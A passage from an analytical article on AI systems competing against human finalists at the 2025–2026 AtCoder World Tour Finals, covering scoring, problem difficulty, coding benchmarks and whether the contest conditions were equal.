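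The other eleven finalists must each have scored 0, 900, 1,800, 2,500, 3,400 or 4,300, the only totals that A, B and D allow. Zero is a realistic result at this level. In AtCoder's *Algorithm Finalists* (2026), a page of player profiles, Kevin090228 hoped to solve at least one problem. peti1234 hoped for "a positive score", despite coming fifth in an earlier final. tour1st aimed to "Reach Top 11", in a field of twelve. These answers are partly jokes, but they suggest that 4,300 was a good score, not the result of a bad day for the humans.

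tour1st was not the favourite. Four other finalists had higher AtCoder ratings, and the leader of the qualifying ranking, tourist, was more than 400 rating points ahead. Surprises like this are to be expected in a contest with only five problems, where a single solution can be worth 2,500 points. ecnerwala, another finalist, credited one problem with winning the 2024 final. On another day, the top human might have been someone else with a quite different score.

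OpenAI's first place was more secure. Its system could have missed any one of the five problems and still won, since even missing D or E alone would have left it with 5,800 points. If it had missed both, it would have had 3,300 and tour1st would have beaten it.

### Why the unsolved problems weren't the two hardest

Understanding AI reported that OpenAI solved two problems that none of the humans could, which were C and E. Dębiak singled out a different pair, D and E, as unusually hard even for AtCoder. The pairs can't be the same, because tour1st scored more than 3,300, which was impossible without points from D or E.

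Other evidence supports Dębiak's judgement of D and E. Minaiev, the OpenAI researcher who commented on the livestream, said they were significantly harder than any AtCoder problem his team had seen. He had an interest in stressing their difficulty, but AtCoder's point values support his claim. The same problem-setter, maroonrk, wrote the Algorithm finals in both years, and the most valuable problem in 2025 was worth 2,000 points. D and E made up 60% of all the points in 2026, compared with 52% for the last two problems in 2025.

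A human solved D but nobody solved C, even though C was worth 1,000 points less. One possible reason is that the finalists chose to spend their time on D, and few worked on C for long. Someone who has solved A and B and has time for one more problem should prefer D if their chance of solving it is more than 60% of their chance of solving C. For example, a 20% chance of solving D is worth 500 points on average, while a 30% chance of solving C is worth 450.

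C may also have been harder for people than maroonrk expected. The points reflect the setter's judgement before the contest, and a problem can turn out to depend on an idea that none of the finalists thinks of. AtCoder's mirror contest, *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm(Open Contest)* (2026), provides a way to test this because other people could try the same five problems. If many of them solved C, the finalists probably neglected it.

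The AI and the humans didn't find the same problems hard. OpenAI's system solved C quickly but took about three hours to solve D, which at least one person also solved. Solving C was perhaps the most impressive result of the contest, though it is less impressive if most of the finalists spent their time on D.

### An example of a thinking-heavy problem

Dębiak wrote that AtCoder's onsite Algorithm problems have a reputation for requiring a lot of thought and relatively little programming. AGC029F, tour1st's favourite AtCoder problem, is a good example of the kind of problem the finalists and the AI had to solve, although it comes from an earlier AtCoder Grand Contest and is probably easier than D and E.

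In everyday terms, a town has one more building than cable companies. Each company has a list of buildings it can reach and must lay exactly one cable between two buildings on its list. The program must choose cables that connect all the buildings, or report that this is impossible.

There are too many combinations to try them all. With 41 buildings and 40 companies that each list three buildings, each company can lay its cable in three ways. That makes 3⁴⁰ combinations, about 12 quintillion, and the real problem allows up to 100,000 buildings.

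A natural shortcut is to go through the companies one by one and let each lay any cable that links two parts of the town that aren't linked yet. This is fast but can give the wrong answer. Suppose the town has four buildings and three companies with these lists:

- Company 1: town hall, library, school
- Company 2: town hall, library
- Company 3: school, station

If Company 1 links the town hall to the library, Company 2 can only lay a second cable between the same two buildings, and the school and the station remain cut off. Company 1 should have linked the town hall to the school, but it couldn't have known this from its own list.

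The solution starts from the fact that a valid network has one cable fewer than there are buildings, which is just enough to link the town if no cable is wasted. Every building except the town hall then has exactly one cable that leads towards the town hall. There are as many of these buildings as companies, so in any valid network each company can be responsible for connecting a different building from its list.

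Finding such a pairing is a standard problem called bipartite matching, with fast textbook methods for solving it. In the example, only Company 3 can reach the station. Company 2 must then take the library, since the town hall doesn't count, and Company 1 takes the school.

The program now builds the network outwards from the town hall. When a company's list includes a building already in the network, the company lays a cable from that building to its own. Company 1 connects the school to the town hall, Company 2 connects the library to the town hall, and Company 3 connects the station to the school.

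It is less obvious why this always works, because there may be many possible pairings and the program takes the first one it finds. Suppose it gets stuck with ten buildings left. None of the ten companies responsible for them can reach the network, so all ten of their cables must run among those ten buildings. Nine cables are enough to link ten buildings, so at least one is wasted, and the town has no cables to spare. No other choice of cables could have worked, so the program can safely report that the task is impossible.

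The finished program is fairly short. Most of the work is in seeing that a question about networks is really about pairings, and then proving that any pairing works. A contestant who thinks of the pairing but not how to build the network from it scores zero, the same as one who made no progress. So we can't tell how close anyone came from the fact that no human solved E.

### The seven hours

OpenAI's system started quickly, scoring 3,300 points on problems A, B and C. Minaiev said that in tests on earlier contests the system had typically solved every problem in under an hour, and The Decoder compared its progress on A, B and C with those tests.

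Dębiak reported on X that after two hours OpenAI's system had still not solved D or E, despite several attempts. The humans were also making slow progress. None had solved more than one problem, so even a finalist who had started with D would have had only 2,500 points.

OpenAI's system solved D after about three hours, which took it to 5,800 points. No human got past 4,300, so this turned out to decide the contest with about four hours left. The system had probably been in first place for most of the time before that too. A human could have passed the 3,300 points it had before solving D only by solving both D and a 900-point problem within about three hours, and nobody had solved more than one problem after two hours.

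OpenAI's system solved problem E some time in the last four hours, shortly after Minaiev had left the livestream. By then it could no longer lose to tour1st's final score, but solving E gave it full marks. Before the contest, Minaiev had expected full marks, but he called the result unexpected because D and E were much harder than the problems his team had used for testing.

Dębiak took the slow progress on D as a sign that AI had moved past the stage where it either finds a correct solution quickly or is completely helpless. A system at that earlier stage would gain almost nothing from a longer contest, because it would never solve what it hadn't solved in the first hour. In this contest, OpenAI earned 5,000 of its 8,300 points on problems it solved after the first two hours.

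Minaiev's tests on earlier contests could not have shown this clearly, because when a system solves nearly every problem within an hour, there is little chance to see how it handles problems that take longer. Problems D and E were hard enough to provide that chance.

It is harder to tell how the system solved D. It may have built on its failed attempts as a person would, keeping the parts that worked and looking for the step that didn't. But it could also have succeeded late by making many separate attempts, without learning from earlier ones. If each attempt had a 1% chance of succeeding, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 would give 95%. Minaiev described the system as a model with a small harness for using more test-time compute, which fits both explanations.

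Dębiak's remark holds in either case, because repeated attempts don't help a system that has no chance of solving the problem. But the remark is based on two problems in one contest, and the system might have failed on another problem of the same difficulty.

### Why 93% and 9.5% aren't comparable

OpenAI scored 8,300 points, 93% more than tour1st's 4,300. That percentage measures something different from Dębiak's 9.5% lead in the 2025 Heuristic Division. A post on X put the two side by side, which makes the AI's advantage in 2026 look about ten times as large as the human advantage in 2025.

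Under the 2025 Heuristic system, a slightly worse program gets a slightly lower total, so close scores are common among good entrants.

Algorithm scores increase in large steps. The highest possible total below the full 8,300 is 7,400, which an entrant gets by solving everything except one 900-point problem. An entrant with full marks therefore either ties with the runner-up or leads by at least 12%. OpenAI could not have led by 9.5%, even if another entrant had missed full marks only because of a small bug in problem A.

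The percentage also changes a great deal with a single solution, or with AtCoder's choice of point values:

| What might have been different | OpenAI | tour1st | OpenAI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the actual result) | 8,300 | 4,300 | 93% |
| tour1st also solves C | 8,300 | 5,800 | 43% |
| tour1st doesn't solve D | 8,300 | 1,800 | 361% |
| OpenAI doesn't solve E | 5,800 | 4,300 | 35% |
| A to E have their 2025 point values | 6,600 | 3,200 | 106% |
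| Every problem is worth one point | 5 | 3 | 67% |

The last two rows involve exactly the same solutions as the actual result. The lead changes only because the problems have different values.

OpenAI also had the maximum score, so its lead over tour1st could not have been larger than 93%, even if its system had solved all five problems in the first ten minutes.

Even within 2026, comparing percentages between the divisions is misleading. If the posts about the Heuristic final were right, OpenAI scored four times as much as the best human, a lead of 300%. The Algorithm final would then look like the closer contest, but the two scoring systems are too different to justify that conclusion.

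The Decoder's "5 to 3" is a better short description because it is at least a count of something definite. But it gives every problem equal weight, so problem A, which OpenAI's system solved quickly, counts as much as problem E, which took it more than three hours.

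## What open-ended and exact problems each test

Finding the shortest tour of a set of points is a good exact problem with 15 points and a good heuristic problem with 1,000. The two versions require quite different work from a contestant.

### One question at two sizes

Suppose a courier starts at a depot, visits 14 addresses and returns. There are about 87 billion possible orders. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need about 87 seconds, but contest programs usually get only a few.

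A much faster method discards partial routes that cannot be part of the shortest tour. Suppose two partial routes start at the depot, visit A, B and C in different orders, and then stop at D. One is 31 km long and the other 28 km. From D, the courier has the same addresses left in both cases, so any way of finishing the tour adds the same distance to both, and the program can discard the 31 km route.

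The program therefore has to store only one distance for each combination of a set of visited points and a last point. There are 2^15 sets and 15 possible last points, which makes 491,520 combinations. From each, it tries up to 15 next points, so the whole search takes 15² × 2^15 ≈ 7.4 million steps and runs in a small fraction of a second.

A contestant who thinks of this can write the program in a few dozen lines. To check it, they might write a second, slow program that tries every order, and compare the two on random maps with seven points, where there are only 720 orders. If the shortest tour is 84 km, a program that prints 85 earns nothing. Once AtCoder accepts the program, there is nothing left to improve. (This is a textbook method, so the problem would be far too easy for a final.)

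With 1,000 points, the same method would take about 10^307 steps. Specialised exact programs can often solve problems with 1,000 points, but not reliably in two seconds. They are also little help with unusual puzzles like the robots and walls. So the contestant builds a reasonable tour and improves it.

The first version might always go to the nearest unvisited point. It takes a few minutes to write and already earns a score. Next, the contestant might have the program replace two legs of the tour, A–B and C–D, with A–C and B–D, reversing the stretch between them. If the old legs were 9 and 8 km and the new ones are 6 and 7 km, the tour is 4 km shorter, regardless of the other 998 legs. There are about 500,000 pairs of legs to try.

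Most of those changes would join points that are far apart. If the program considers only each point's ten nearest neighbours, it has about 10,000 changes to try and can make far more progress in two seconds. The contestant might then add simulated annealing, or a move that shifts three neighbouring stops to another part of the tour. They run each new version on a few hundred random maps and keep it if the average tour gets shorter. When the contest ends, a shorter tour probably still exists, and usually nobody there knows how much shorter it is.

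### Comparing the two as tests

| | Open-ended problem | Exact problem |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Any valid answer earns something | None in the Algorithm Division |
| Best possible answer | Usually unknown | The problem-setter has a method that finds it |
| Scoring one's own program | Easy, on as many practice cases as one likes | One can find mistakes but rarely rule them out |
| Steady tinkering | Earns a little more each time | Earns nothing until the program is right |
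| One missing idea | Costs part of the score | Costs the whole problem |
| Separating the best entrants | Fine differences, almost no ties | Large steps, with time to break ties |

A packing problem shows why partial credit matters. *FrontierCS* (Mang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of open-ended problems, includes one in which programs must pack irregular blocks into as small a grid as possible. A human expert's blocks filled 87% of the grid, while OpenAI's GPT-5 filled 47%. Both packings were valid, so a test that checked only validity would have scored them the same.

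In a heuristic contest, an entrant can measure its own program almost as well as AtCoder can. The main things it doesn't know are the hidden cases and how well everyone else is doing. Checking an exact program is harder, because it may fail only on a rare kind of input. In *AetherCode*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) automatically generated tests for olympiad and university contest problems, and these caught 89.9% of the wrong programs in their collection. The remaining tenth passed every test until experienced competitors wrote harder ones. A contestant's own tests have the same weakness, so an entrant who can prove that a method works has an advantage.

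Missing the key idea also hurts a contestant much more in an exact contest. Without it, an Algorithm finalist scores zero on the problem, while a Heuristic finalist can still submit the nearest-point tour. That finalist may be far behind, though, as the reported fourfold gap in 2026 suggests. *Idea First, Code Later* (2026) separates the idea from the programming by giving language models a written explanation of the solution. On 83 problems from seven contests, explanations from strong models helped weaker ones, and the combination sometimes did better than the strong model alone, so some of the weaker models' failures must have come from not finding the method.

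Heuristic scores separate good entrants more finely than algorithm scores do, but small differences are less reliable. A 1% lead might disappear with other test cases, whereas the meaning of a solved algorithm problem is clear.

### ALE-Bench

A Heuristic final has only one problem. *ALE-Bench* (Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader measure, using a benchmark built from 40 past AtCoder Heuristic Contests. Its team included people from Sakana AI and AtCoder, and AtCoder supplied the original problems and rankings.

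One of the tasks is a harder version of the courier's tour. A program has to choose 50 of 1,000 food-delivery orders and plan a route that reaches each restaurant before its customer. Sakana AI estimated the number of combinations at roughly 10^200.

Within the time limit of the original contest, which ranged from a few hours to about two weeks, an AI system can run its program on practice cases any number of times and look at pictures of the results. It may then submit one program for final scoring. The benchmark calculates where that program would have ranked in the original contest and converts the rank into a "performance" figure, usually between 0 and 3,500. Unlike raw scores, these figures can be averaged across contests because they share one scale.

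The first results, from spring 2025, are now history:

| Entrant | Average performance | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, first working program | 841 | 40 |
| o3, first working program | 1,044 | 40 |
| Average human | 1,260 | – |
| o4-mini, up to four hours of revisions | 1,520 | 40 |
| ALE-Agent, up to four hours | 1,879 | 10 |

o3 and o4-mini were both OpenAI models. This version of Sakana AI's ALE-Agent used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the ten problems it attempted were harder on average than the full set. Its average performance would have put it in the top 6.8% of human contestants.

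The models were much less consistent than people with similar ratings. With four hours of revisions, o4-mini had an AtCoder rating in the top 11.8%, but its average performance was in the top 22.3%. Excellent results raise an AtCoder rating much more than bad ones lower it, so an inconsistent entrant can be rated higher than its average performance suggests. o4-mini achieved a performance of 2,400 or higher, an excellent result, on 5% of the problems, slightly more often than people with similar ratings. But it reached 1,600 on only about a third of the problems, while those people did so more than half the time. An entrant this inconsistent could win a one-problem final and do badly on the next problem.

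By late 2025, the best models could write a valid program for practically every task. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* page reduces the results of 102 models to "accepted" or "not accepted", and two versions of GPT-5.1 have a perfect score. A perfect score is almost no evidence of how good their programs were, since the nearest-point tour would also be accepted.

A result from November 2026 is more informative, although it covers only one of the 40 problems. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build*, Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 work on AHC039, where a program must draw a polygon with horizontal and vertical sides. ALE-Agent's program would have come fifth in the original contest. With the best set of instructions, Claude's programs beat the winning human program. Claude had up to 15 half-hour sessions, compared with four hours for the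 human contestants, and the problem had been public since 2024.

Those instructions told the agent to prefer bold changes to safe, small ones. Liang and colleagues gave other agents the opposite, conservative values, and ran each version ten times. Each bold run beat every conservative run. The bold agents also usually beat agents without such instructions. Small, steady improvements earn points on a problem like this, but they seem to earn more when the agent is also willing to abandon its current approach.

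### A benchmark of exact problems

Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) uses 18 problems from three years of the International Olympiad in Informatics, the world championship for school pupils. The olympiad gives partial credit by splitting each problem into subtasks, but a program earns a subtask's points only if it passes all of that subtask's tests.

As of 29 October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon both had 100%. Neither had internet access or received a verdict on its programs during the attempt, so the models had to check their own solutions. That is harder than in the Algorithm Division, where AtCoder tells entrants straight away whether a solution is right. The 2026 problems came out after the developers had trained the models, so the models can't have memorised the solutions.

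A year earlier, *LiveOIBench* (Zou, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) had placed GPT-5 at about the 82nd percentile of human contestants on 403 olympiad problems. That was a different and larger set, so the two numbers don't measure the same thing. But the Vals AI benchmark is clearly no longer useful for comparing the best models, because the two leaders both score 100% and a better model couldn't score higher.

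ALE-Bench should stay useful for longer because its problems have no known best answer. Its performance figures also have a maximum, since a program can't rank higher than first among the people who entered. But the raw scores can keep rising after that, so one can still compare two AI systems that both beat every human.

### Which kind of problem suits AI?

Open-ended problems reward trial and error, and AI can do far more of it than people. Sakana AI estimated that a person revises a program about a dozen times in a four-hour contest, while an AI system can make about 100 revisions. Sakana's own agent produced hundreds or thousands of candidate programs. Every revision gets a score, so a system can make progress without understanding the problem very well. On ALE-Bench, four hours of revisions raised o4-mini's average from 841 to 1,520.

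However, more attempts didn't help equally in every contest. ALE-Agent averaged 2,285 on short contests but only 1,474 on long ones, where people had a week or two to develop more elaborate solutions. Sakana AI noticed that the agent sometimes kept polishing parts of a program that hardly affected the score. In late 2025, Mang and colleagues similarly found that models often settled for a method that worked and never looked for a much better one, and that giving them more room to reason didn't close the gap with experts. These results come from older models, and the 2026 Heuristic final suggests that the weakness has shrunk considerably.

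Exact problems are useful mostly for training. The programs are short and the answers are right or wrong, so a developer can have a model write a program, test it, and reward the model if every test passes. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this kind of training on contest problems in Python and C++. Exact problems are also more plentiful. Ginsburg (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describes training on 22,000 of them, while two of the largest collections of open-ended problems have only about 240 and 40, according to *FrontierSmith* (2026).

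That shortage may not last, because the *FrontierSmith* system turns exact problems into open-ended ones. One of its methods makes the inputs more general, much like increasing the tour problem from 15 points to 1,000.

Trial and error also helps on exact problems. On the 2025 olympiad, Ginsburg's smaller model scored 130 points before special training and 291 after it. When it could also test and revise its solutions repeatedly, it reached 468, above the gold-medal threshold. The repeated attempts added slightly more points than the training. Olympiad subtasks give a system some partial scores to work with, so the gain might be smaller in the Algorithm Division.

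In spring 2025, Imajuku and colleagues wrote that leading models were already close to top human contestants on exact-problem benchmarks, while o3's first working heuristic programs were worse than the average person's. The AtCoder finals alone would give the opposite impression, that open-ended problems suit AI better, because an OpenAI model came second in the Heuristic final a year before one entered the Algorithm final.

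Later that year, OpenAI's systems did very well in contests with exact problems. The Decoder reported that one ranked sixth against 330 people at the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics. At the ICPC World Finals, GPT-5 solved eleven of the twelve problems and an experimental model solved the last one on its ninth submission. Their combined score would have been enough for first place. No AI won an ordinary AtCoder Heuristic Contest, which sets open-ended problems, until Sakana AI's agent did in December.

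So the one-year gap at AtCoder probably has more to do with the finals themselves than with a general advantage on open-ended problems. The Algorithm final's problems are unusually hard, and its scoring gives no credit for progress short of a solution. In 2025 OpenAI's heuristic program scored about 9% lower than Dębiak's and came second, while a system that got 91% of the way to solving every Algorithm problem would have scored zero. The Heuristic model also had ten hours of feedback, which may have helped it make up for weak first attempts. If anything, AI seems to have become good at exact problems first, except for the hardest ones.

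### What neither kind says about software work

In both divisions, AtCoder specifies what the program should do. A delivery company might ask for "shorter routes" when it wants fewer late parcels, or drivers who get home by six, and the programmer has to find that out. The routing program has to work with dispatch software that other people wrote over many years, and keep working when the company buys electric vans with a shorter range. Drivers may also ignore it if they don't trust the routes. Contest programs start from an empty file, and usually nobody has to maintain them.

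Heuristic contests are closer to some real jobs than Algorithm contests are. Imajuku and colleagues point out that the tasks resemble delivery routing, crew scheduling and factory planning, and that professionals in these fields take part. The Heuristic final tests a difficult part of writing optimisation software, but most programmers rarely do anything like it.

Some evidence suggests that gains in one coding skill may not carry over well to others. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) tested models that developers had trained further to fix reported problems in real software projects. The extra training brought little or no improvement on contest-style problems. It also didn't reliably help with other tasks in real software, such as writing a missing piece of Django, a widely used web framework that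 supplies almost half the tasks in the best-known benchmark for fixing reported problems.

These results concern transfer from software projects to contests, whereas for OpenAI's system one would want to know about transfer from contests to software projects. The models were also small, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The study is still a good reason not to treat "coding ability" as a single skill that any coding test measures. A model trained narrowly for one kind of task may have improved at little else.

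Narrow training may be less of a concern with OpenAI's systems. After their olympiad and university results, OpenAI stressed that it hadn't trained the systems specifically for each competition, The Decoder reported. When a general model improves at many things at once, a better contest result is more likely to come with better software work, though the result doesn't show how much better.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* tries to measure economically valuable work more directly. It gives AI agents long tasks and counts one as passed only if the agent completes all of it. But a program marks the results against hidden reference answers, so the test leaves out much of what makes the delivery company's request difficult.

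A good overall score on software tasks can also be a poor guide to how a model will do on a particular job. *IDE-Bench* (2026) gave models 80 tasks that involved changing several files in a project. Some pairs of models had almost the same overall result, but on several tasks one model always succeeded and the other always failed. A company that wanted help with its dispatch software would probably learn more from trying a few models on its own past jobs than from the results in Tokyo.

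## Checking whether people and AI competed on equal terms

OpenAI's systems and the human finalists worked on the same problems, and AtCoder ran all their programs on the same judge. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how much computing power its models used to write those programs in either year. It is also unclear whether the AI could keep working during the 2026 night break, and how much AI help the finalists could use.

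### The conditions one by one

In this table, "documented" means that AtCoder published the condition, and "OpenAI" means that someone at the company stated it.

| Condition | Heuristic 2025 | Heuristic 2026 | Algorithm 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start and finish | Documented: 09:00 to 19:00 | Partly documented: two days, no submissions from 22:00 to 08:00 | Length documented: 420 minutes |
| Internet access for the AI | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI: none |
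| Software around the model | Unknown | Unknown | OpenAI: a small harness |
| Submission limits | Documented: five-minute wait | Documented: five-minute wait | Documented: five-minute penalty per wrong attempt |
| Human help during the run | Press report: none | Unknown | Unknown |
| Computer that runs the submitted programs | Documented: AtCoder's judge | Documented: AtCoder's judge | Documented: AtCoder's judge |
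| Computing behind the model | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

AtCoder's contest pages give no separate rules for the AI, so the table assumes that the ordinary limits applied to it. For 2025, The Decoder reported that the model competed under the same rules as the people and ran on its own for ten hours. That information probably came from OpenAI.

The two entries marked "OpenAI" come from Minaiev's comments on the 2026 Algorithm livestream. According to The Decoder, he said the system had no internet access and its model was comparable to GPT-5.6, which OpenAI was about to release. The Heuristic contest had ended the day before, so OpenAI may have used the same system under the same conditions, but he doesn't seem to have said so.

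Human help is hard to define, since someone at OpenAI must at least have started the system. It would matter much more if an engineer had watched its progress, steered it away from a bad idea or picked which program to submit. There is no sign that this happened in 2026, and AtCoder called the entrant an "AI agent", which suggests that it worked alone.

### Two meanings of "identical hardware"

According to heise's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), everyone in the 2025 final worked on identical hardware that AtCoder provided. Other press reports that month used similar wording.

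This is true of the judge, where it matters because a program had two seconds for each test case in 2025. A program that searches by trial and error could try about twice as many changes in that time on a machine twice as fast, so OpenAI would have had a real advantage if it had run its submitted program on faster computers of its own.

The model almost certainly did not run on the same kind of computer as the finalists used, although the phrase could be read that way. OpenAI's large models run on specialised chips in data centres, while a finalist's computer only has to edit and test code. The judge can still treat their programs identically, just as it could if a thousand people had written one of them.

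The 2026 harness was meant to use more test-time compute, but Minaiev did not say how much. A single contest might have cost a few thousand dollars or a few million.

Other companies have been more open about the resources they used. Sakana AI published figures for its win in AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058. In four hours, its agent made 2,654 calls to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2,119 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which together is about one call every three seconds. The total cost was about $1,300, including about $1,000 in model fees. A keen amateur could have afforded that. Without a figure from OpenAI, nobody can say whether the same is true of its entries. Sakana AI's costs are a poor guide because OpenAI may have used far more computing and doesn't pay retail prices for its own models.

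### How the limits affect each side

The five-minute wait between heuristic submissions rarely slows a person down, since writing and testing a change may take much longer, but it seems to restrict an AI that can produce a new program every minute more tightly.

In practice, the wait between submissions probably doesn't restrict the AI much either, because entrants can privately test changes to their programs as often as they like. The wait only limits how often they can check their scores against the others. If OpenAI ran 100 copies of its model and each copy tried one change every five minutes, they would try 12,000 changes in ten hours, and the system would only have to submit the best of them.

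Entrants can also test privately without limit in the Algorithm Division, but they can confirm that a program is correct only by submitting it to AtCoder's judge. The contest rules list no maximum number of submissions, so an entrant with 30 different programs for problem E could submit them all. If the last one worked, the 29 failures would add 145 minutes to a penalty that is used only to break ties. People could do this too, but they would need enough time to write 30 programs.

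Dębiak made a similar point about the 2025 contest in an interview, *Competition shows humans are still better than AI at coding* (2025). He said typing speed "bottlenecked" people, while an AI could try many small adjustments very quickly. He compared the model to one person cloned many times and working in parallel, and thought many copies of an average person could sometimes beat a single exceptional one.

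The ten-hour limit also affected how Dębiak designed his program. According to a Korean newspaper profile (홍, 2026, *AI 만들던 남자, AI와 맞붙어 이겼다…10시간 승부 가른 '생각의 힘'*), he thought that a program that planned groups, routes and walls together would be too complicated to write in the time. Instead, he put the robots in one group, sent them along a set route and had the program search for better walls. At the end, the program individually moved any robots that had missed their destinations. This design was quick to test, and he would have lost little time if it had failed. Although the simple design won, there is less need to simplify when a model can write code in minutes.

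### Sleep and the night break

After the 2025 final, Dębiak wrote that he had slept "maybe 10 hours in the last three days" (Galka Reczko, *'Humanity has prevailed (for now!)'*, Euronews, 2025). The final took up only ten hours of those three days, so it can't have been the main cause of his lack of sleep. According to heise, he was exhausted from several competitions over the three days. The time difference may have added to his tiredness, since 9 a.m. in Tokyo was 2 a.m. in Poland, where he lives.

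Dębiak was short of sleep, a handicap the model did not have, and he might have won by more if he had been rested. It is hard to know how much the lack of sleep hurt his performance, because he overtook the model near the end of the contest, when he was presumably most tired.

The 2026 Heuristic final lasted two days, with a ten-hour break in which people could sleep. Nine of the finalists told AtCoder how long they usually sleep, and their answers average about eight hours, so the break was long enough for a normal night's sleep if they stopped working. Most of the finalists probably had no jet lag, since eleven of the twelve gave their country as Japan.

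It isn't clear whether the AI stopped working during the overnight break. AtCoder only stopped accepting submissions, which doesn't prevent anyone from working. If the contest was open for about 24 hours outside the break, an agent that ran all night would have had about 40% more working time than a person who went home and slept. A finalist could also have left a program running overnight to tune its settings, if AtCoder allowed it.

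The extra hours probably don't explain OpenAI's win by themselves. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the agent's score, so one more night would not have been enough. But the agent might have scored lower if it had stopped for the night, and nobody has published a score from the end of the first day that would help to estimate the difference.

### Could the finalists use AI?

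Human finalists in the Heuristic Division could probably use AI, within limits. A month before the 2025 final, AtCoder's *Introduction of Generative AI Rules in AHC* (2025) announced rules for all heuristic contests from the 49th regular contest onwards. That seems to include the finals, although the main rules listed for the finals don't mention AI help. Another AtCoder final, the team event *第三回マスターズ選手権*, explicitly applies the same rules.

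Under those rules, AtCoder (2025) let people ask a model for ideas, have it write code from a description, and use agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code. It banned scripts that generate many programs and choose among them by score, as well as agents that do this internally. One reason it gave was the risk of a "pay-to-win" contest.

If these rules applied in Tokyo, a human finalist could get help with a program but could not use the method that Sakana AI's agent used and OpenAI's probably did too. This is the clearest difference between the rules for the two sides. Sakana AI needed special permission to enter ordinary contests, and OpenAI presumably had a similar exemption for the exhibition match.

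It is unclear how much AI help the finalists actually used. Stanislaw Eysmont, a friend of Dębiak's, told Galka Reczko that the 2025 contest involved "no documentation, no prompts", though he may have been describing how Dębiak worked rather than an official rule. Dębiak's remark about typing speed also suggests that he wrote most of his code himself. In 2026 the finalist yosupo jokingly added ChatGPT Pro to the list of competitive programmers they respect, which gives little reason to think they avoided AI. The win by OpenAI's agent is more impressive if some of the finalists it beat relied on AI.

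The Algorithm finalists most likely had no AI help. AtCoder's *Regarding Rule Changes in ABC, ARC and AGC* (2025) bans generative AI from its three main series of algorithm contests, except for translating problems with a set prompt, and restricts internet searches. The full rules from AtCoder (2025) name only those three series, so they don't strictly cover the finals. But finalists qualify through one of those series, so it would be odd to ban AI there and allow it in the final.

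### The sponsor's choices

OpenAI sponsored a contest in which it competed, and it may have helped decide when to compete. The human finalists qualified on a year of results, including poor ones. OpenAI could test its systems privately on old contests and stay away until they were good enough. Understanding AI gives this as the reason OpenAI was absent from the 2025 Algorithm Division. A company that does this will have a public record that overstates how good its systems are, because their defeats happen only in private tests.

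OpenAI took a risk by entering the 2025 contest, which it lost. AtCoder also announced the matches in advance in both years, so OpenAI could not have run its system in secret and revealed only a good result.

AtCoder also chose the problems and judged the programs automatically, so it controlled the parts of the contest that a sponsor would most want to influence. The 2025 Heuristic finalists think well of wata_admin, who set their problem, and half of the 2026 Heuristic finalists named "wata" among the programmers they respect. In 2026 the organisers picked a heuristic problem meant to favour people and offered 600,000 yen to anyone who beat OpenAI, their sponsor.

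There is no evidence that OpenAI influenced the problems or the judging. If sponsorship mattered, it more likely affected what AtCoder asked of OpenAI. An organiser with no financial ties to OpenAI might have found it easier to insist that the company limit its computing power, or at least publish how much it used.

### Equal rules or equal resources?

The best case that the contests were fair is that everyone had the same problem and the same judge, and the best program won. Contests between people don't equalise resources or adjust scores for them either. Dębiak had about twenty years of practice, and bowwowforeach, a 2026 Heuristic finalist, spends holidays maintaining a personal library of code and tools. A company that needs a better delivery schedule by tomorrow will also care more about the schedule than about how many copies of a model worked on it, if it can afford them.

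On the other hand, AtCoder describes the Heuristic final as an individual competition, and a thousand programmers sharing one account would not be an individual. If OpenAI's system was in effect a large team, its win doesn't show that one copy of the model is better than one finalist. AtCoder also tries to limit unequal resources when people compete with each other. Seven weeks after the 2026 finals, it began to ban most generative AI in short heuristic contests. *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) explains that people who pay for expensive plans can get better models, longer reasoning and more attempts. AtCoder is also considering an official AI service with a fixed credit limit, to give everyone the same amount of help.

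The argument for equal resources is strong, but "equal" is hard to define. A resting person uses about 100 watts, or one kilowatt-hour in ten hours. A server with eight of the most powerful AI chips can use that much in about six minutes, so an equal energy limit would leave the AI almost no time. An equal spending limit would be much more generous. Sakana AI's agent cost about $325 an hour when it won its contest, within the range a very good consultant might charge.

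Equal rules are enough to judge whether OpenAI could produce a better program than the finalists in the time allowed, and in 2026 it could in both divisions. To judge whether its model is a better or cheaper programmer than the finalists, readers would also need to know how many copies OpenAI ran and what they cost. OpenAI could publish those figures for both years without rerunning anything.

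## Working out what improved in a year

OpenAI's 2026 system may have done better than its 2025 one for any of three reasons. The model may have become better at solving problems. OpenAI may have used more test-time compute, the computing a model does while it works on a problem. Or the company may have improved the harness, the software that runs the model many times, tests its programs and selects which to submit. Any of these can raise a contest score, so the score alone isn't enough to tell which of them happened.

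To separate the effects of the model, the compute budget and the harness, one would have to change one of them and keep the other two fixed. Running both years' models in the same harness, with the same budget and on problems new to both, would show how much the model improved. Giving one model ten times the budget would show the effect of compute, and changing only the harness would show the effect of the harness. OpenAI hasn't published any such test for AtCoder.

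Tests like this are easy to get slightly wrong. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave five models the same setup on 68 open mathematical conjectures, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours for each attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the others solved none, which suggests that the model made the difference. But the test counted GPT-6 Astra's usage at about half its real price, so attempts that reached the $300 limit really cost $545 to $572. If the costs given for the two solutions, $218 and $247, were undercounted in the same way, both went over the intended limit.

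### What OpenAI has disclosed

Most public information about the 2026 system comes from Minaiev's livestream comments, as The Decoder reported them. He described a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness, and said OpenAI could not have solved most of the 2026 problems six months earlier.

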